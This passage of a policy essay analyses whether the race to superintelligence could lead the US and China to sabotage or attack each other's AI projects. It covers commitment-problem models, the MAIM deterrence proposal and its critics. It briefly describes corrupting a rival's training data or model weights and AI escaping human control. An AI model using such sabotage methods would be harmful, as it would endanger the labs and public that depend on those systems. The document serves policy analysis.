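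More recent polling suggests that Americans still want both a lead in AI and safety rules. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed more than 3,000 adults. About four in five thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% also wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, and only 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The Special Competitive Studies Project urges the United States to outcompete China, so it had little reason to exaggerate support for going slower.

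This was an ordinary poll, so it doesn't show how people would have answered after reading about a Chinese breakthrough. It also took place more than a year before Kimi K3. Still, the answers suggest that most voters reject the choice politicians ask them to make when they use China as an argument against safety rules. The Senate's refusal to block state AI laws in July 2025 is consistent with that.

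## Proposals to sabotage a rival's AI project

Some players in RAND's exercises wanted to hinder China's AGI programme. Export controls do that slowly. A government that wanted faster results could corrupt a model during training, cut the power to a data centre or bomb it. Even a cautious and well-informed government can have reason to attack a rising rival, though preventive action looks reckless when it could start a war between nuclear powers over something the rival has not yet done. Since early 2025, American strategists have argued about whether AI creates a reason for such an attack.

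### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, tried to explain why states fight when they could bargain instead. War destroys things that both sides value, so some division of the prize should always leave both better off than fighting. If two states each have a 50% chance of winning a province, and a war would ruin a tenth of it, each can expect 45% of the province's value from fighting and 50% from splitting it evenly.

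One reason two states may fight anyway is that each hides or exaggerates its strength, so they cannot find the right bargain. The other is the commitment problem, in which they can see a good bargain but one of them will have an incentive to break it later. A state that expects to be much stronger next year can promise to keep its demands modest, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The declining state can foresee this, so the problem remains even if it understands its rival's intentions perfectly.

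In Fearon's account, a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it does not expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and Germany's ally Austria-Hungary might have broken up as a result. Russia could not have made a believable promise of restraint, which made German leaders readier to risk a war. Fearon thinks this fear contributed to the First World War but did not cause it alone.

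### When attacking now pays

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large and how fast a shift in power must be to cause a war. Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 each year, and the winner of a war keeps whatever is left of it for good. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the declining state's chance of winning a war now.
- *q* is its chance of winning from next year on.
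- *d* is the weight it gives next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1.
- *c* is the share of the prize that a war would destroy.

Attacking now is worth *p*(1 − *c*) a year on average. To keep the peace, the rising state can give up the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. But from next year it could get (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and the declining state will get at most 1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*). This year counts for 1 − *d* of the average and all later years together for *d*, so peace is worth at most

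(1 − *d*) + *d*[1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)] = 1 − *d*(1 − *q*)(1 − *c*).

Attacking pays if *p*(1 − *c*) is larger than this, which simplifies to

*p* + *d*(1 − *q*) > 1 / (1 − *c*).

If a state has a 70% chance of winning now and gives next year a weight of 0.95, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize, the right-hand side is 1.11. If the state's chance of winning is about to fall to 20%, the left-hand side is 1.46, so it should attack, because fighting is worth 0.63 a year and peace at most 0.32. If its chance will fall only to 65%, the left-hand side is 1.03 and peace can be worth up to 0.70 a year, so it should not attack. The state should attack only if its chance will fall below about 57%.

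The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the state's chance of winning fell from 70% to 20% by five percentage points a year, the declining state would never gain by attacking, because the rising state could compensate it for each year's small loss. A rising state can also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. The joint AI laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would work similarly.

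If a war would destroy at least half of the prize, attacking is never worthwhile, because the right-hand side is then at least 2 and the left-hand side is always below 2. A nuclear war between the United States and China would presumably destroy far more than half of what they value, so on this reasoning neither should start one to stop the other's AI programme, however far behind it expects to fall.

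This limit does not apply when a government expects its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. The limit normally holds because the rising state would suffer from the war too and should concede something to avoid it, but no concession protects a country from an AI that nobody controls. Such a government could therefore have reason to attack even if the war would do it terrible harm.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. Under Powell's condition, that risk depends on how suddenly the advantage would arrive.

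### Why sabotage is more tempting than war

Sabotage destroys much less than war, so the limit hardly applies to it. If *c* is 1% instead of 10%, the right-hand side of the condition drops to 1.01, and a decline from 70% to 65% is enough to make an attack worthwhile. But the formula assumes that the winner's victory is permanent, and sabotage usually only delays a rival. By 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, had wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and in June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites.

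A saboteur may also go unpunished, because the victim may not find out who was responsible. For a single operation, a government might compare the two sides of this inequality:

chance of success × value of the delay > cost of the operation + chance of being identified × cost of retaliation.

Suppose delaying the rival's project is worth $50 billion, the operation costs $100 million and retaliation would cost $100 billion. With a 10% chance of success and a 2% chance of being identified, the operation has an expected benefit of $5 billion and an expected cost of $2.1 billion. If the chance of being identified rises to 5%, the expected cost rises to $5.1 billion, which is more than the expected benefit. Better methods of tracing attacks could therefore deter some of them.

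Karl Mueller of RAND argues in a 2025 volume by RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, that when an attack costs almost nothing, a government has little reason to refrain even if it will probably fail. But he notes that an operation subtle enough to hide may also do little damage. He adds that a threat to answer sabotage with sabotage may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it would gladly accept damage to its own project in exchange for greater damage to its rival's. This helps explain why Root's simplest game ends in mutual sabotage.

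### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal based on this temptation is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Either prospect threatens rivals' survival, so they will act before they know which will happen. AI projects are also easy to damage and hard to protect. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect sabotage, and this should discourage it from trying.

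They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues think it already exists and deny that they are calling for attacks. They want to make it more stable, and to combine it with competition in AI and with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The possible measures against a rival's project form a ladder:

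1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with training data, model weights or chip factories, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the conflict widens.

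For deterrence to work, states have to notice a bid for dominance in time. Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much power and give off so much heat, and burying one would add years and enormous costs to its construction. To learn what goes on inside, states would first rely on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". Later, states might agree to AI-assisted inspections, which could check for violations while revealing as few secrets as possible.

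Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems conduct AI research without human help. They distinguish this from research in which AI only assists people, but the distinction is becoming harder to apply. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI already did much of the work of building its successors. An outside observer would find it very hard to tell when AI had begun to do all of that work.

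Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people and be less likely to start a wider war. In Mueller's discussion of deterrence, a state might instead put its data centres near civilians to make an attack look more likely to escalate. Both effects are plausible, because a remote location makes an attack less harmful and therefore more tempting.

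### What the critics objected to

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published the first detailed criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr repeats the main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Critics doubt that either China or the United States could carry out a threat to sabotage the other's AI projects. Mazarr writes that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, and that neither could hit all of the other's without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that data centres are large and exposed, laboratories leak information, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They are probably right that a state could spoil one training run, but stopping a whole country's AI development is harder. An attacker that crippled Anthropic would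 still face OpenAI and Google, and one that crippled Moonshot would still face Alibaba and DeepSeek.

A state may also continue its AI project despite the threat. Rehman and colleagues point out that giving up a project leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If the project has even a one-in-ten chance of surviving, the state might as well continue, unless the attack would do further damage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if the state continues, because the state has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it refuses to negotiate, its rivals learn how determined it is. This is a reasonable case for using the threat to slow a rival down, but in making it they partly concede that the threat might not deter the rival.

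The most serious objection is that a state could misjudge its rival's progress. Mazarr doubts that intelligence could ever be good enough to justify starting a war, since superintelligence has no obvious threshold. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also think vague threats can work. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how severe the attack would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

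A research method inside a data centre is much easier to misjudge than a power grid failure, which everyone would notice, so the grid is a poor comparison. When American analysts overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s, the main result was unnecessary spending. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a similar mistake could lead a state to attack a programme that did not exist.

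Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who is behind it. But they want states to use small attacks to communicate growing alarm, and a warning is useless if the recipient doesn't know who sent it. A laboratory whose training run fails for no apparent reason may just blame its engineers and start again.

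Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reject the RAND researchers' charge that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and its rivals are defending themselves. But it is unclear who decides what counts as a bid for dominance. American officials could see the long lead that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 as time for safety research, while Chinese officials could see it as the kind of bid that MAIM is meant to stop.

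Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest defence is that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is true of poor intelligence about rivals' projects and of sudden breakthroughs, but a declared readiness to attack gives governments another reason to hide their own projects and suspect each other's. They also compare MAIM with American action to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, which is that China has hundreds of nuclear weapons to retaliate with and Iran had none.

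*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Whether sabotage will become easier or harder is difficult to predict, because models such as Mythos could help either the laboratories or their attackers.

### Would AGI give anyone a good reason to attack?

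In the Perry World House volume, Fearon argued that AGI would probably not justify a preventive attack. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. To overcome this deterrent, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

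Fearon thinks neither a disarming strike nor a perfect missile shield is likely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse. For example, if 1,000 independent steps each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could smuggle bombs into the other country instead.

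Fearon argues, in Powell's terms, that *q* does not fall very far for a nuclear power. This is convincing about invasion. But Fearon himself argued in 1995 that a declining state attacks because it fears a worse peace, and nuclear weapons protect a country less well against losing its export markets or having to accept another country's terms on chips. Fearon replies that a nuclear state can resist coercion over anything vital by raising the risk of nuclear war. Many interests are important but not vital, however, and a state is more likely to respond to threats to those with cheap sabotage than with war.

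Mueller's chapter is about what leaders believe. A government may attack if it wrongly thinks its rival is about to become invincible, and will not if it overlooks a real danger. Mueller also doubts that China would necessarily want to stop American progress. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then steal their results and put them to better use, in which case sabotage would destroy what it hoped to copy.

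Mueller describes three ways to discourage preventive attacks, each with drawbacks:

| Approach | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Spare data centres, better security, or striking the attacker's weapons first | Defences are expensive, and an attacker can choose whatever remains weak. Striking first could start a war. |
| Threaten and respond | Promises to retaliate | An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little to fear. |
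| Reassure and reward | Shared technology, openness about research | The rival may become stronger, and either side can withdraw its promises. |

A state cannot fully combine these approaches, because it can't both secure its data centres and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. But it can get better at tracing attacks without threatening anyone. Mueller also advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its military. This restraint would take almost no effort, but AI companies that need investors have every reason to exaggerate.

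Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster transition to AGI would be safer. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states can only guess at one another's progress. She thinks similar uncertainty led to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962. She therefore wants a faster transition in which governments can track each other's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power in use. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is the danger. Companies already cut the time they spend testing their models, and a government that fears losing its nuclear deterrent might strike on incomplete information. He expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people.

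Kreps has a good answer to one of Fearon's two explanations for war, that states misjudge each other's strength, but not to the commitment problem, which exists even when both sides can see exactly what is coming. A faster transition makes the commitment problem worse. In the earlier example, a decline of 50 percentage points in one year justified an attack, while the same decline over ten years did not. A fast transition would be safe only if both countries reached AGI at nearly the same time.

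Brundage would let a coalition of states threaten military action in extreme cases, but only against a state that had broken agreed safety rules. This improves on MAIM because governments would know in advance what would provoke an attack. However, the proposal requires rules that the United States and China have not agreed on, and a way to check compliance. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn that inspections intrusive enough to tell military AI from civilian AI could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses. Inspectors who learn a data centre's weak points would also learn how to sabotage it.

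### Mazarr's case for restraint

Under Mazarr's proposed strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and make its power grids, computer networks and data centres better able to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

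The promise is the weakest part, as Mazarr partly admits. It faces the same commitment problem as any promise between rivals, and neither side could verify that the other was refraining from secret sabotage. Resilience doesn't require trust. If spare data centres and backups let a project recover within days, an attack achieves little, which lowers *p* for any state considering one.

Hendrycks and Khoja would regard some of the same measures as provocative. They want states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that could look like drastic escalation, because a project that nobody can stop would frighten everyone else. Mazarr thinks that each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate kept the peace in the Cold War, and that MAIM reverses this by making first strikes a permanent threat.

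Which of them is right depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with much faster progress in some fields than in others, and years of delay before discoveries become factories or weapons. If so, power would not shift enough in any single year to justify an attack, and protecting data centres would calm both sides. But if a recursion could produce superintelligence within months, protecting a laboratory well might persuade a rival to use missiles. The evidence so far favours Mazarr, since better models have not yet given any country sudden military dominance, but it is weak evidence about a recursion, which would be a new kind of event.

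Mazarr's strategy also does less harm if its assumptions are wrong. Backups and secure power supplies are useful against criminals, terrorists and rogue AI agents as well as against China, whereas a policy of preventive attacks helps only if the feared breakthrough is real and the attacker recognises it in time.

### Rehearsing intervention and preparing to steal AGI

In August 2026 CNAS advised American policymakers to hold an exercise in which officials work out when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. It also advised them to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first, and wanted the government to track the resources going into AGI and the performance thresholds that advanced models pass. CNAS warned that the race could increase the risk of military conflict.

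The exercise is sensible whether or not the United States should ever intervene. Officials who rehearsed an attack might discover that they couldn't identify the right moment or the right target, and it is better to learn this before a real attack. The exercise would be useful only if it included a team that plays China and can retaliate. RAND's Two Moonshots had no such team.

Theft is less destructive than sabotage because it narrows the gap by helping the country that is behind and leaves the other country's project intact. It may also relieve the fear that would otherwise lead to an attack, because a state that can copy its rival's AGI within weeks will not stay weak for long. But stolen model weights are of limited use without enough chips to run them. Theft can also look like preparation for sabotage, since copying a model may require much the same access as corrupting it, and a company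 that finds an intruder may be unable to tell which one the intruder intended.

### Has any government adopted such a policy?

No government appears to have declared that it would sabotage a rival's AI project to prevent AGI or superintelligence. Mazarr judges that neither Washington nor Beijing thinks this way. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which the use of AI matters as much as having the best models. Their handling of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 supports this view, since neither government acted as if it expected to lose everything to its rival's AI within a year or two.

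A government could plan sabotage in secret, but this would not amount to MAIM, because a threat cannot deter a rival that does not know about it.

Governments may also be able to sabotage a rival's AI project even if they have no policy of doing so. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water and transport companies so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied involvement. The agencies were worried about a military conflict, for example over Taiwan, and did not describe the intrusions as a response to American AI. But data centres also need electricity and water, so a government with that kind of access could use it against an AI project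 even if it had not originally planned to.
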